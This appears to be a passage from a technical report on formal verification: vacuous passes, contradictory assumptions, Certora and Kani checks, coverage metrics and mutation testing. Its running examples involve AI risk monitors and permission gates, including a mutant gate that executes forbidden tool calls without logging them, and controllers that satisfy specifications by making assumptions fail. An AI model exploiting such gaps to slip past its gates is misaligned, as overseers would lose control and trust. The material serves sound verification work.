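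The thorough check did much better on a property that required the output to be valid whenever an operation started with valid inputs. A number was valid if it fell outside a class of very small values that the model didn't support. Of the 24 replacements in this formula, 20 passed. When Purandare and Somenzi examined them, they found that the environment didn't assign a value to the input that starts the multiplier, and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid at all times, so they could strengthen the property by dropping its conditions.

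Another circuit tracked the smallest and largest numbers in a stream. The check found no bug, but it showed that the property could be stronger. The property described what could follow a reset, when the stored minimum has the largest possible value and the stored maximum is 0. The top bit of each number was enough to recognise this state, so the property could use a simpler condition.

Purandare and Somenzi also give an example of noise. In the dining philosophers problem, neighbours at a round table share chopsticks, and no two of them may hold the same one. The property describes each philosopher as thinking or as holding the left chopstick, the right one or both. If the model stores this as two bits, one per chopstick, the check correctly reports that parts of the formula are unnecessary, but the shorter formula is equivalent to the original and so verifies nothing more. In one dining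 philosophers model, a single formula accounts for 40 of the 547 surviving replacements, presumably for this reason.

They considered the noise an acceptable tradeoff. Their algorithm checks the original formula and all its replacements in a single pass, instead of running the model checker separately for each replacement. It uses the states that satisfy one version as bounds when it computes the states that satisfy another. In most cases this took about as long as ordinary model checking, and occasionally it was faster.

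### Disagreements over the definition

Replacing one occurrence at a time has an awkward consequence when a formula mentions something twice. Consider the logical tautology that an answer always has a flag or has no flag:

□ (flagged ∨ ¬flagged)

Replacing the first "flagged" with false gives □ ¬flagged, and replacing the second with true gives □ flagged. Both formulas fail for any monitor that flags some answers but not others. The check therefore reports a non-vacuous pass for a formula that no system could violate.

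The obvious repair is to replace both occurrences with the same x. The formula □ (x ∨ ¬x) holds for every x, so the pass now counts as vacuous. But the definition must also specify what x can stand for. In the original definition, x could be any formula written with the signals in the model, and Armoni and colleagues showed in 2003 that the verdict could then depend on irrelevant details.

Suppose a model has only one state, in which a monitor is on, and the property to check is "if the monitor is on now, it will be on at the next step". Because the model never changes state, every formula is either always true or always false in it. "If x now, then x at the next step" therefore holds for every x, and the property counts as vacuous. If we add a clock signal that alternates between high and low and has no connection to the monitor, the rule fails when x is "the clock is high". The property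 is then no longer vacuous, although neither it nor the monitor has changed.

Armoni and colleagues instead let x be any pattern of true and false over time, whether or not the model has a signal that follows it. Under their definition, the monitor property is non-vacuous with or without the clock, and the tautology about flags is still vacuous. For formulas about individual runs, the check is in the same complexity class as model checking. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed in 2010 that this definition is again sensitive to irrelevant details in branching-time logic. Their own definition avoids this, but checking it can take exponential time for CTL formulas in general. For formulas that only state what must hold on all runs, the check is no harder than model checking.

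Gurfinkel and Chechik's 2004 paper takes up a different complaint, which is that "vacuous" or "not vacuous" is too little information for anyone who has to fix the problem. Suppose the gate has to satisfy

□ (dangerous → (held ∨ blocked))

and the check reports that neither "held" nor "blocked" matters. One explanation is that the gate both holds and blocks every dangerous answer, so that either part of the rule would do on its own. Another is that the scorer never rates any answer as dangerous, in which case both parts could go at once. The first is harmless redundancy, and the second may mean that the scorer is broken. To tell them apart, one has to replace several parts together. With n atomic parts, a complete analysis can take up to 3ⁿ model-checking problems, which is 59,049 for a formula with ten.

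Gurfinkel and Chechik reduce the work by adding truth values. In the simplest version, a part of the formula gets the value "matters" instead of true or false. Then "a or matters" is true when a is true, so the part makes no difference, and "matters" when a is false. With more such values, one pass through the formula can track several parts, although the worst case is still exponential.

Smaller changes than replacing a part with true or false can also be informative. Samer and Veith (2004), in *Parameterized Vacuity*, argue that the common definition of vacuity describes only extreme cases. In their approach, one can replace a requirement with a stronger version, for example replacing "eventually reviewed" with "reviewed at the next step". If the stronger version also passes, the developers may want to promise it instead.

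Other researchers thought the existing definitions already reported too much. In *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004), Namjoshi treats vacuity as a flaw in the model checker's justification for a property. Under his definition, a part is vacuous only if no proof of the property uses it, whereas under the earlier definitions it is vacuous if even one proof doesn't use it. If the gate both holds and blocks every dangerous answer, one proof of the rule relies on "held" and another on "blocked", so both parts are vacuous under the earlier definitions but not under Namjoshi's.

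Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) make a similar complaint from the user's side in *Vacuity in practice*. They note that verification engineers don't regard every vacuity found as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity require computationally heavy algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. An earlier conference paper, *Temporal antecedent failure*, proposes returning to the original idea of vacuity, a condition that never comes true, and extending it to temporal formulas.

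This seems to contradict IBM's experience that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem, but IBM used a narrower check. It replaced one carefully chosen part of each formula, which mostly catches conditions that never arise. A thorough check also reports redundant wording, as with the philosophers. For a safety claim, it makes sense to check the condition first, since that takes one extra run and a vacuous pass found this way is rarely a false alarm. The thorough check is worth the extra effort for the few properties the claim mainly depends on.

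### Vacuity checks in current tools

*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers now run a vacuity check as a standard step after verification. It adds that the software around AI agents usually relies on hand-written checks, such as commands and test suites, and that no equivalent tool exists for these.

Some research tools test only whether a requirement's condition can occur. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes one called MELA, which learns models of systems that combine software with physical equipment. For a requirement of the form "always, if α then β", MELA also uses the model checker NuSMV to check whether the model can reach a state where α holds. If it can't, MELA reports vacuous satisfaction as a separate verdict. This would catch the agent that cannot ask for permission but not the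 automatic approvals.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, present a verifier for the small computers that run industrial machinery. One of their examples shows how a vacuous pass can point to a bug. A program that ships with a commercial controller board is meant to let people switch on a stairwell light with a button. Pressing the button triggers an instruction that turns a variable on if it is off. In the same cycle, another instruction reads the new value and turns the variable off again. The verifier checks variables only at the end of a cycle, when the button variable is always off. The property "whenever the button variable is on, the light is on" would therefore pass vacuously. Replacing "the light is on" with false gives "the button variable is never on", which would pass too and reveal that the button doesn't work. Dantas and colleagues instead found the bug through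 a warning their tool gives when two such instructions can fire in the same cycle.

Hardware engineers have also begun to use language models to write assertions, the properties they check against a chip design, which creates new ways to get a vacuous pass. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) warns that signals in the generated assertions may not match those in the design, which can lead to vacuous proofs. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) lists vacuous passes as one reason why generating assertions isn't enough. *LASA* (2025), a system that generates security properties for chips, includes Kupferman and Vardi's theorems in its prompts so that the language model can judge whether its own properties are vacuous. That might help to filter early drafts, but once a design exists, a model checker can calculate whether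 a property is vacuous, so there is little reason to rely on the language model's judgment.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and researchers sometimes write its task as a temporal formula. An agent that should take every hazardous item to a depot could satisfy the formula by never picking one up. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) proposes a measure of vacuity for behaviour learned this way.

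Formulas copied from ordinary model checking can cause vacuous passes in training episodes, because these end after a fixed number of steps. No step follows the last one, so *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* counts any statement about the next step as false at the last step. "At every step, the monitor will be on at the next step" is then false in every episode, even if the monitor stays on throughout. A rule with that statement as its condition would therefore pass whatever the agent did.

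### What a non-vacuous pass leaves open

The theorem that a risk score always lies between 0 and 1 would pass every vacuity check described here. As a formula it is

□ (0 ≤ score ∧ score ≤ 1)

and replacing either half by false produces a formula that fails in every system. Both halves therefore count as affecting the result. The check treats "0 ≤ score" as a symbol that could be true or false, and takes no account of the logistic function that makes it true. Vacuity detection finds parts of a formula that do no work in a particular system, but all the parts of a very weak property may be doing their work.

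A non-vacuous property can also be the wrong one. The working version of the email agent passes □ (request → ◇ grant), and both replacements fail, as they should. But the formula allows the agent to send emails without asking anyone. Worse, it requires the human to approve every request eventually, so a version in which the human could permanently refuse a request would fail verification. The developers presumably wanted a rule that the agent sends an email only after an approval, and replacing parts of the formula they wrote would not produce that rule.

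Changing the formula is only one way to look for weaknesses. Coverage methods instead change the system and check whether the property still holds. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, describes how to look for vacuity in a specification before there is any system to check.

The verdict also depends on the model. Large systems often need a simplified model, and the usual kind allows everything the real system can do and some things it can't. If a rule about all runs holds in such a model, it holds in the real system too. But the model's requests may all occur in runs that the real system doesn't have. In 2010, Gurfinkel and Chechik gave an example of a property that is non-vacuous in the simplified model and vacuous in the real one. Under their definition, a rule about all runs that passes vacuously in the simplified model also passes vacuously in the real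 system.

Some vacuous passes are intended. A scheduler that gives each process a turn in rotation grants access whether or not a process has requested it, like the automatic approvals in the email example. This is a sensible way to guarantee that no process waits forever, but automatic approval defeats the purpose of having the email agent ask. The formula and the verdicts are the same in both cases, so someone who knows what the system is for has to decide whether the vacuous pass is a problem.

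Rules about emergencies often pass vacuously because the model leaves out the emergency. If the sensors in a model of a chemical plant never fail, the rule "if a sensor fails, the valve closes" will pass even if the valve is stuck open. Since real sensors do fail, the engineers should add sensor failures to the model and run the check again rather than delete the rule.

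## Testing the assumptions

In the chemical plant, leaving sensor failures out of the model made one rule pass vacuously. A bad assumption can affect more rules, because the verifier may use it in every proof. If the assumptions contradict each other, every property passes.

Suppose a developer is checking the code that blocks risky answers, and the file contains these lines:

```
assume score > 0.8;
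assume score < 0.2;
assert blocked;
```

To prove the third line, the verifier looks for a counterexample, which would be a run that meets both assumptions but doesn't block the answer. No score is both above 0.8 and below 0.2, so no such run exists and the assertion passes. The opposite assertion, `assert !blocked`, would pass for the same reason.

Ordinary logic gives the same result. If the score is above 0.8, then "the score is above 0.8 or the code blocks the answer" is also true. The second assumption rules out the first alternative, leaving "the code blocks the answer". The argument uses no facts about blocking, so the same steps would prove any other conclusion.

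### How reasonable requirements conflict

A contradiction between two adjacent lines is easy to spot, but Certora's *Checking Specifications* notes that real contradictions often come from combinations of requirements. Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain.

Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a rule in which each step looks sensible. A recipient starts with a balance of zero. Someone deposits money in the contract and then transfers a positive amount to the recipient, whose balance should now be positive. The rule uses the same record for both calls, which includes how much money the caller attached. But `deposit` fails if the caller attaches no money, and `transfer` fails if the caller attaches any. By default the verifier ignores runs in which a call fails, so it has no runs left to check.

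Certora's *Vacuity* gives another example, in which a rule assumes that someone tries to subtract more from a user's balance than it holds. The contract aborts when a subtraction would go below zero, so the verifier again ignores every run. The rule's author presumably wanted to know what happens in the case the verifier ignores. The remedy is to tell the verifier to keep failed calls and then assert that this one always fails.

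Unless the user switches on an extra check, Certora's verifier reports such rules as verified.

### Asserting something false

In most program verifiers, a developer can easily do the extra check by hand by adding `assert false` after the last assumption. Any run that reached this line would violate the assertion, so if the assertion verifies, no run reaches it. In the example with the scores, `assert false` would verify, and the developer would know that the proof about blocking was worthless.

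Moving the `assert false` line upwards helps to find the cause. If it fails after the first assumption but verifies after the second, adding the second makes the assumptions contradictory. In code with branches, each branch needs its own `assert false`, because one placed at the end fails if any branch is reachable.

This test can miss a contradiction. Verifiers such as Dafny rely on solvers that sometimes stop without an answer, so `assert false` may fail only because the solver ran out of time before finding the contradiction. A concrete input that meets all the assumptions is better evidence that they are consistent.

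The test also doesn't show whether the assumptions exclude too much, because one surviving run is enough to pass it. Certora's *Built-in Rules* describes a related problem with a check that each function in a contract can finish without failing. In its example, a function loops over a list and does a complicated calculation for each item. With an empty list, the function finishes immediately and passes the check, even if part of the calculation is unreachable. A more thorough version of the check picks up to ten interesting points in the code by default and searches for a run that reaches each one.

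A verifier can also find some contradictions from a proof it has already completed. Dafny's solver proves a goal by showing that the assumptions, the facts about the code and the negation of the goal can't all be true together. It can then list which of these it used. If the negated goal isn't on the list, the statements that are on it must contradict each other. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb, 2025) uses such lists to automatically detect vacuous proofs in Dafny, along with redundant specifications and code that no specification constrains. But the solver may list statements it didn't need, so finding the negated goal on the list doesn't prove that the assumptions are consistent.

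Dafny can optionally warn about contradictory assumptions, but some contradictions are deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the author assumes the opposite of the conclusion and shows that this is impossible. The author can mark an assertion as part of such a proof to suppress the warning.

### Certora's sanity checks

Certora offers five automatic checks on rules and invariants. The basic mode runs the first two in the table, and the advanced mode runs all five.

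| Check | What it flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Requirements that no run can meet | x is above 2 and below 1. |
| Trivial invariant | An invariant that holds even in states the system can't reach | x² is at least 0. |
| Assertion tautology | An assertion that holds even without the rule's requirements | x is below 2, or at least 2. |
| Assertion structure | An assertion that a simpler one could replace | If the unsigned number x is below 5, it is at least 0. |
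| Redundant requirement | A requirement that earlier ones already imply | x is above 3, and x is above 2. |

The vacuity check tests only whether a run can reach the end of the rule, so it can't detect an assertion that is always true. *Checking Specifications* has a rule meant to show that a transfer moves some money. The rule records the receiver's balance before and after the transfer, but its assertion compares the balance after the transfer with the current balance, which is the same number. Runs reach this assertion, so the rule passes the vacuity check, but the tautology check flags it.

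The tautology check also considers the code of the contract's functions. If a function returns the square of its input, Certora counts "the result is at least 0" as a tautology. The theorem that a risk score lies between 0 and 1 is also a tautology by this definition, although it would pass the vacuity checks used in model checking.

The definition also classes some good theorems as tautologies. Without a limit on file size, the theorem that the Lean version of zlib loses no data would be true on every input, so it would count as one. Certora's advanced mode flags some correct rules, so Certora recommends starting with the basic mode.

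The structure check resembles replacing parts of a formula in model checking. In the table's example, the condition "below 5" has no effect, because an unsigned number is never negative. Certora suggests that the author may have meant the number to be signed. A redundant requirement is usually less serious, since removing it leaves the rule unchanged, but it can show that the author misunderstood an earlier requirement.

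### Cover statements

Someone who suspects that the assumptions exclude too much can describe a situation and have the verifier search for a run that reaches it. Hardware engineers do this with the `cover` statement in SystemVerilog, a language for describing and checking chip designs. For a circuit that handles requests, they might search for a run in which a request is followed by a grant. They can then inspect any run the tool finds step by step.

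Kani, a model checker for Rust programs, has a similar statement. In an example from Kani's *Cover statement*, the test code builds a list of any length below 5, and a cover statement is added to confirm that lists of length 5 are possible. It shows that they aren't. An `assert false` would have missed this, because the test still runs to the end with shorter lists.

In a blog post, Kani's developers (2023) suggest covering cases such as an empty array or a pair of equal integers. When Kani finds a run that reaches one of these cases, it can turn the run into an ordinary unit test, whose concrete input shows that the assumptions are consistent. For a risk monitor, useful cases might include an empty answer, an answer in Welsh and a score above the blocking threshold.

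Kani also distinguishes between a condition that can't hold at some line and a line that no run can reach. In one example, code comparing two non-empty ranges of numbers enters an outer branch if the second range starts after the first ends, and an inner branch if the second also ends before the first does. Both conditions can't hold at once, so Kani reports that the cover statement in the inner branch is unreachable. Kani's *Line coverage* describes a mode that finds such lines without hand-written cover statements by inserting an `assert(false)` before every statement.

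Cover statements test only the situations their author thought to name. Their position also matters, because an assumption in Kani affects only what comes after it. A cover statement near the top of a test can therefore succeed even if a later assumption excludes the same case.

### Markers that skip a proof

Verifiers usually let an author assume a fact in the middle of a proof, which is handy during development. In Dafny the author can write `assume {:axiom} P`, where `{:axiom}` marks P as unproved. Reviewers should search for these markers first, because a search takes seconds and each result is an unproved assumption in the proof. Dafny's `audit` command lists them.

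An assumption can be false without contradicting anything. *Assume Statements*, part of the documentation for the Java verifier OpenJML, shows a function that searches an array for a zero and returns its position. The loop has no specification yet, so the code assumes what should be true after it, and the function verifies. But if the array is empty, no position exists and the assumption is false. The `assert false` test wouldn't detect this mistake, because when an array contains a zero, the assumption holds and execution reaches the end.

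A verified program can behave incorrectly even when its assumptions are true. Rustan Leino, who created Dafny, reported a small program that sets a variable to 2 and prints it, then chooses a new value for it equal to 3 and prints it again. The statement that chooses the new value carries the axiom marker, which excuses the author from proving that such a value exists, though one obviously does. The program verified with no errors but printed 2 both times, apparently because the compiler had produced no code for the marked statement. This was a compiler bug in one version of Dafny, and the verifier could not detect it.

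Some assumptions concern things outside the program, so they can't be proved from its text. Sourceware's *Pragma Assume*, from an Ada compiler's manual, gives the example of code that needs a certain integer type to have at least 64 bits. The Assume statement documents the assumption and can also check it when the program runs.

Searching for markers won't find every assumption. A precondition needs no marker, because the function's caller is responsible for establishing it. Unverified code may not do so, so a reviewer also has to read the preconditions of every function that such code can call.

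### Requirements for a system that doesn't exist yet

Engineers often write requirements months before there is any code to check them against. Some bad combinations are detectable even then. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give this example:

- If someone holds the button for more than 5 seconds, the assistance function never stays off for more than 10 seconds.
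- Nobody ever holds the button for more than 3 seconds.

A system can satisfy both requirements, so a search for contradictions finds nothing. But the second requirement prevents anything from ever triggering the first. One remedy is to limit the second requirement to the time before startup, so that someone can hold the button for longer afterwards.

Post and colleagues turn each requirement into an automaton with clocks. They run the automata side by side and check whether each requirement can reach the last stage before a violation. In the example, the first requirement's clock has to pass 5 seconds, but the second requirement keeps it from going beyond 3.

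Researchers checked more than 200 requirements for ten components in car projects at Bosch. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, one had a single vacuous requirement, and one was too hard for the program to analyse. They believe that vacuous requirements are frequent while people are still writing them, and that manual reviews remove most of them. The Bosch result is consistent with that, though it comes from one company.

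Fisman and colleagues use a broader definition, which they call inherent vacuity. A formula is inherently vacuous if replacing some part of it with an arbitrary x gives an equivalent formula. For example,

□ (busy → ◇ grant) ∧ □ (¬busy → ◇ grant)

looks like a policy with separate rules for busy and quiet periods. In fact it means □ ◇ grant, that grants keep coming forever, and replacing "busy" with anything else wouldn't change that.

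One could instead call a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to requiring the same part of the formula to be irrelevant in every such system, even though the new definition lets the irrelevant part differ between systems. If each part matters in some system that satisfies the formula, those systems can be combined into a single one that can start as any of them. The combined system satisfies the formula, and does so non-vacuously because every part matters in it.

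The first definition has a practical advantage because a tool can check it without a system. The tool searches for a run that satisfies the original formula but not the one with the replacement. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent. This problem is in the same complexity class as checking whether any system could satisfy the formula.

Inherent vacuity can come from a beginner's mistake. Someone who wants to require that an error signal stays on once it comes on might write

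□ (error → (error U error))

where "a U b" means that b happens at some point and a holds until then. If the error signal is on, "error U error" is already true, so the formula holds in every system. The correct version is □ (error → □ error).

Redundancy seems to be much more common than requirements that nothing can trigger. Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on a real hardware block with 50 formulas in its specification. In one set of 17, 9 were redundant. That doesn't mean anyone should have deleted all 9. Whoever wrote the grant policy might keep the longer version because the rules for busy and quiet periods will differ later, but knowing that they don't differ yet is still useful.

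### Systems that break their own assumptions

Many specifications have the form "if the environment behaves in certain ways, the system will do its job". A system can satisfy such a specification by doing its job or by causing the environment to violate the "if" part. The second is a particular concern in reactive synthesis, where a tool builds a controller automatically from the specification. The tool looks for any strategy that makes the whole statement true, and the easiest one may be to make the "if" part false.

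The guide to Spectra Tools, which helps engineers to write such specifications, has an example about a vehicle that carries cargo between stations. Two of its assumptions are:

- The vehicle always eventually finds a station.
- When the motor stops, the vehicle stays where it is.

The controller can stop the motor between stations and leave it off. By the second assumption, the vehicle never moves again, so the first assumption is false and the controller no longer has to deliver anything. The two assumptions are consistent, since a vehicle that keeps driving can satisfy both, so an `assert false` test would not detect the problem.

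The same specification has a quicker loophole. It assumes that lowering the fork turns the cargo sensor on at the next step and that driving backwards turns it off. If the controller does both at once, the environment must break one of these assumptions immediately.

A specification is well-separated if the system can never force the environment to violate its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, checked 79 specifications and found that many were not well-separated. Vacuous parts are also common in GR(1) specifications, and removing them can make synthesis considerably faster.

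*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes the check in a tool for building robot controllers. The tool keeps the assumptions but replaces everything the system must do with one impossible goal. If the system still has a winning strategy, it can only win by making the environment break an assumption. This is the same idea as `assert false`, except that the tool searches for a strategy instead of a single run.

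When the check finds a problem, *Spectra* (2019) can show how the system would force the violation and highlight a minimal set of assumptions that makes the violation possible. For the vehicle, the two assumptions about stations and stopping form such a set. One repair is to assume only that the vehicle always eventually finds a station or stops its motor. Stopping between stations would then satisfy the assumption, and the controller would still have to meet its guarantees.

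Another option is to change the synthesis method so that controllers never prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions, even when the specification allows it. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) do this in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*.

Conner and colleagues use the well-separation check only as a diagnosis, so their tool can still build a controller when a specification fails the check. A flawed specification permits cheating, but a particular controller built from it might not cheat. After synthesis, a separate audit looks for deadlocks and for loops from which the robot can't reach its goal. If the audit confirms a defect, the tool doesn't produce the robot's program. In their experiments, some controllers that met their formal specifications did enter such loops. They also compared several ways of writing the rules for retrying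 failed actions, on six versions of four tasks. Only one way gave working controllers for every version under both encodings they tried, within the tests' computing limits.

A well-separated specification can still rest on a false assumption. If the vehicle's battery dies between stations, the vehicle never reaches another station, and the guarantee no longer requires the controller to deliver anything. The controller did nothing to cause this, and no analysis of the specification alone could have predicted it.

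## Altering the system to see whether the property notices

Vacuity checks and tests of the assumptions change the specification. One can also keep the specification, put a fault into the system and run the verifier again. If the property still holds, it doesn't exclude that fault.

*Vacuity in Testing*, by Ball and Kupferman, describes the two approaches as complementary. A vacuity check finds parts of the specification that don't affect whether it holds, while altering the system finds parts of the system that the specification doesn't cover.

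The theorem that a risk score always lies between 0 and 1 passes every vacuity check, so one also needs to test it by altering the system. If a neural network computes the raw number z and the logistic function turns z into the score, one could replace the network with a random number generator and the theorem would still hold. A property that still holds after every such alteration rules out none of the altered systems.

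A property that does constrain the system can still hold after an alteration if the altered part is redundant. A fault-tolerant circuit, for example, should keep working when one component fails. *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) treats such faults as one more kind of alteration.

### Coverage in model checking

In *Have I Written Enough Properties?*, Katz, Grumberg and Geist (1999) try to answer the title question by comparing a system with its specification. They turn the specification into a tableau, an artificial system that does everything the specification allows. Then they look for states and transitions of the tableau that have no counterpart in the real system. Each one is something the specification permits but the system never does.

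In one of their examples, an arbiter decides which of two requesters gets access to a shared resource. They altered the arbiter and deleted a clause from its specification, and the altered arbiter met the shortened specification. The comparison then produced a state that the shortened specification allowed, in which both requesters had access at once. This suggested that a rule about mutual exclusion was missing.

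The method takes a lot of memory, because it has to hold both the system and the tableau, and the tableau can be exponentially larger than the specification. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, also consider it too strict. A system passes only if it does everything the specification allows, but specifications normally leave some choices open. If a policy lets a gate either hold or block a dangerous answer, a gate that always blocks would fail the comparison, though nothing is wrong with it.

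Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, altered the system instead. They defined coverage in terms of signals, which are variables that are true or false in each state. A property covers a state for a given signal if flipping the signal's value in that state alone makes the property fail. Coverage is the share of states that the property covers for at least one signal.

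The AI agent that asks a human for permission to send emails can serve as an example. In the working version, the agent moves from "idle" to "asking" to "approved" and back to "idle", where it may stay as long as it likes. The property is □ (request → ◇ grant), that a grant follows every request. Flipping each signal in each state gives these results:

| State | After flipping "request" | After flipping "grant" |
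|---|---|---|
| Idle | fails | holds |
| Asking | holds | holds |
| Approved | holds | fails |

The property covers two of the three states, so its coverage is 67%. The individual results are more useful than the percentage. Flipping "grant" in the idle state produces an unrequested approval, and the property still holds. If the developers want to rule out such approvals, they need another property.

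Computing this directly takes one model-checking run for every state and signal. Hoskote and colleagues found an algorithm that takes about as much computation as ordinary model checking, but it works only for a restricted class of formulas, and its results don't quite match the definition. Chockler and colleagues point out that it can give equivalent formulas different coverage. For a tautology about a signal, the algorithm returns some states as covered when none should be. Anyone using coverage to look for empty properties should know which algorithm produced the figure.

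Chockler and colleagues' own metrics separate the system from its environment. A system has to cope with every input, so it makes no sense to flip an input signal and check whether the property fails. The researchers also propose a coarser test, which fixes one of the system's internal signals to 0 or to 1 in every state. If the property still holds, the system doesn't need that signal to satisfy the specification. The test takes only one or two runs per signal.

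For the test that flips a signal in one state at a time, they share work between the altered systems, since each differs only slightly from the original. With a million states, the direct method needs a million runs, while their algorithm needs on average about as much work as twenty runs, ignoring constant factors. They also suggest that a model checker should show the user an execution that passes through states the specification doesn't cover, alongside the interesting witness from a vacuity check.

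Under these definitions, a set of properties leaves a state uncovered only if every property in the set does. An engineer can therefore work out how much coverage each property adds, and a tautology adds none.

### What the proof used

Measuring coverage takes less computation if we use the proof the verifier has already found. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) computes which parts of a model a proof needs, using the solver's list of the statements it used. This set is called an inductive validity core. Anything outside the core could change without affecting that proof.

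For the range theorem, the core would contain the logistic function but not the neural network. A developer could see from the core alone that the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor evaluates an answer.

Tomb applies the same idea to Dafny, using binary search as an example. The method takes a sorted list and a number to find, and it has no postcondition. Dafny still verifies the method, because it automatically checks that a program never reads outside a list. Coverage analysis shows that this proof doesn't need the list to be sorted, and that both return statements could return any value, so the program could report every search as a failure and still verify.

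Hardware tools report both the cone of influence and the proof core of a property. The cone of influence is all the logic that could affect the property, while the proof core is the part the proof needed, as *LASA* explains. The neural network is in the range theorem's cone of influence because it affects the score, but it isn't in the proof core. Reporting only the cone of influence would make the theorem look more thorough than it is. *MicroAssert* (2026), a system that generates properties for processor designs, uses the proof core. After each round, it finds the statements in the design that no proof has needed and writes properties aimed at them, until coverage stops rising.

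Even full proof-core coverage doesn't make a property strong. Suppose a program returns a² + b² and the property is that the result is never negative. The proof uses both squares, so the property covers the whole program, but a program that always returned 7 would also pass.

Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, measured how often this happens. Their tool colours each line of a Dafny program according to whether the proof of the postcondition used it, some other check used it, or nothing did. They ran it on 252 programs written by language models, with specifications that human reviewers had already labelled. With its most precise settings, the tool gave 13 warnings of a weak postcondition, all correct, but it missed 21 of the 34 weak postconditions the reviewers had found. The lack of a warning from such a tool is therefore poor evidence that a postcondition is strong.

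### Mutating the code

Mutation testing began as a way to evaluate test suites. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is killed if any test fails on it. Surviving mutants suggest gaps in the tests. The same procedure works with a verifier in place of the tests, and it can find weak properties that proof-core coverage misses. In the example with a² + b², changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives a²b², which is also never negative, so the mutant survives.

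Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, altered 794 Dafny programs to see whether they would still verify. Their tool produced 118,458 mutants, and the specifications killed 82% on average. One survivor came from a method that should return the elements that two arrays have in common. With the block that collects them deleted, the method always returns an empty list. It still verifies because its specification requires every returned element to be in both arrays but doesn't require the method to return all the common elements.

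### A gate and ten mutants

Suppose an AI agent proposes tool calls, such as reading a file or sending an email, and a gate decides which ones to carry out:

```
steps := steps + 1
if permitted(call):
    execute(call)
    log(call)
else:
    refuse(call)
```

The step count starts at 0, the agent may propose permitted and forbidden calls, and executing or logging a call never fails. The gate satisfies three properties: the step count is never negative, every logged call is permitted, and every executed call is permitted. The table shows which of ten mutants violate each property.

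| Mutant | Step count never negative | Every logged call permitted | Every executed call permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts down instead of up | caught | – | – |
| 2. Never counts | – | – | – |
| 3. Treats every call as permitted | – | caught | caught |
| 4. Refuses every call | – | – | – |
| 5. Reverses the permission check | – | caught | caught |
| 6. Executes forbidden calls without logging them | – | – | caught |
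| 7. Logs refused calls too | – | caught | – |
| 8. Never logs | – | – | – |
| 9. Logs permitted calls just before executing them | – | – | – |
| 10. Has "delete all files" on the permitted list | – | – | – |
| Total caught | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The property about the step count catches only a counting error. If the programmer had declared the count as a natural number, the verifier would reject mutant 1 for a type error, and the property would catch nothing.

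The other two properties have the same score, but the one about executed calls is far more useful. It catches mutant 6, which is probably the worst of the ten because it carries out forbidden calls and leaves no trace. The property about logged calls misses mutant 6 and instead catches mutant 7, which records attempts that the gate refused, a record many security teams would want. Properties are therefore better compared by which mutants they miss than by how many they catch.

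Half of the mutants survive all three properties, for different reasons. Mutant 4 is useless, and requiring the gate to execute every permitted call would catch it. Requiring every executed call to be logged would catch mutant 8, and also mutant 6. Requiring the count to equal the number of proposed calls would catch mutants 1 and 2.

Mutant 10 is more worrying because the properties and the gate use the same list of permitted actions. Adding "delete all files" to the list changes both, so the properties still hold. Catching this mutant requires a property that doesn't depend on the list, such as "the gate never deletes all files".

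### Equivalent mutants

Mutant 9 writes the log entry before executing the call, whereas the original gate executes the call first. Neither step can fail, so the same calls run and the same entries appear. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and no reasonable property would fail on it. If the machine could crash between the two steps, the mutant would no longer be equivalent, because the original gate might execute a call without logging it, while the mutant might log a call that never ran.

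No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people have to sort through the survivors. Of the 30,459 survivors in the *MutDafny* experiment, 11,035 were in methods with postconditions. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of these by hand, which took one person eight hours. Of those, 77 pointed to five weak specifications and 157 were equivalent to the original program. They could not classify the other 50.

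More than half of the survivors they checked were therefore false alarms, so a specification that killed 82% of its mutants may be better than its kill rate indicates. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to run the tool on each component as they write it, leaving only a few survivors to examine at a time.

### Mutating the specification

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, reduce the number of false alarms by mutating the specification and leaving the code alone. They start with a system that already has a complete proof and make one small change to its specification, such as replacing ≤ with <. Each changed specification then goes through three filters:

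1. The verifier compares it with the original. If it is equivalent or weaker, the code is bound to satisfy it, so the tool discards it.
2. The tool discards it if the change has made the specification vacuous.
3. The tool runs the whole proof again and discards it if the proof fails.

A mutant that gets through all three forbids something the original specification allows, and the code still satisfies the mutant. The developer then has to decide whether the specification should allow that behaviour. Mutating the specification is closer to a vacuity check than to coverage, because it changes the formula rather than the system. The advantage is that a verifier can often tell whether one specification is weaker than another, while comparing two programs is generally harder. Specifications are also much shorter than the code that implements them, so there are fewer mutants to try.

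Goldweber and colleagues applied this method to 14 Dafny specifications, six of them from real open-source systems. After grouping related mutants and keeping only the strongest in each group, they had 61 surviving mutants and judged 13 of them to be false positives. The smaller specifications took seconds and a verified file server took under five minutes, but two protocols from the Ethereum blockchain took between 80 and 191 minutes per mutated part on a cluster of 21 servers.

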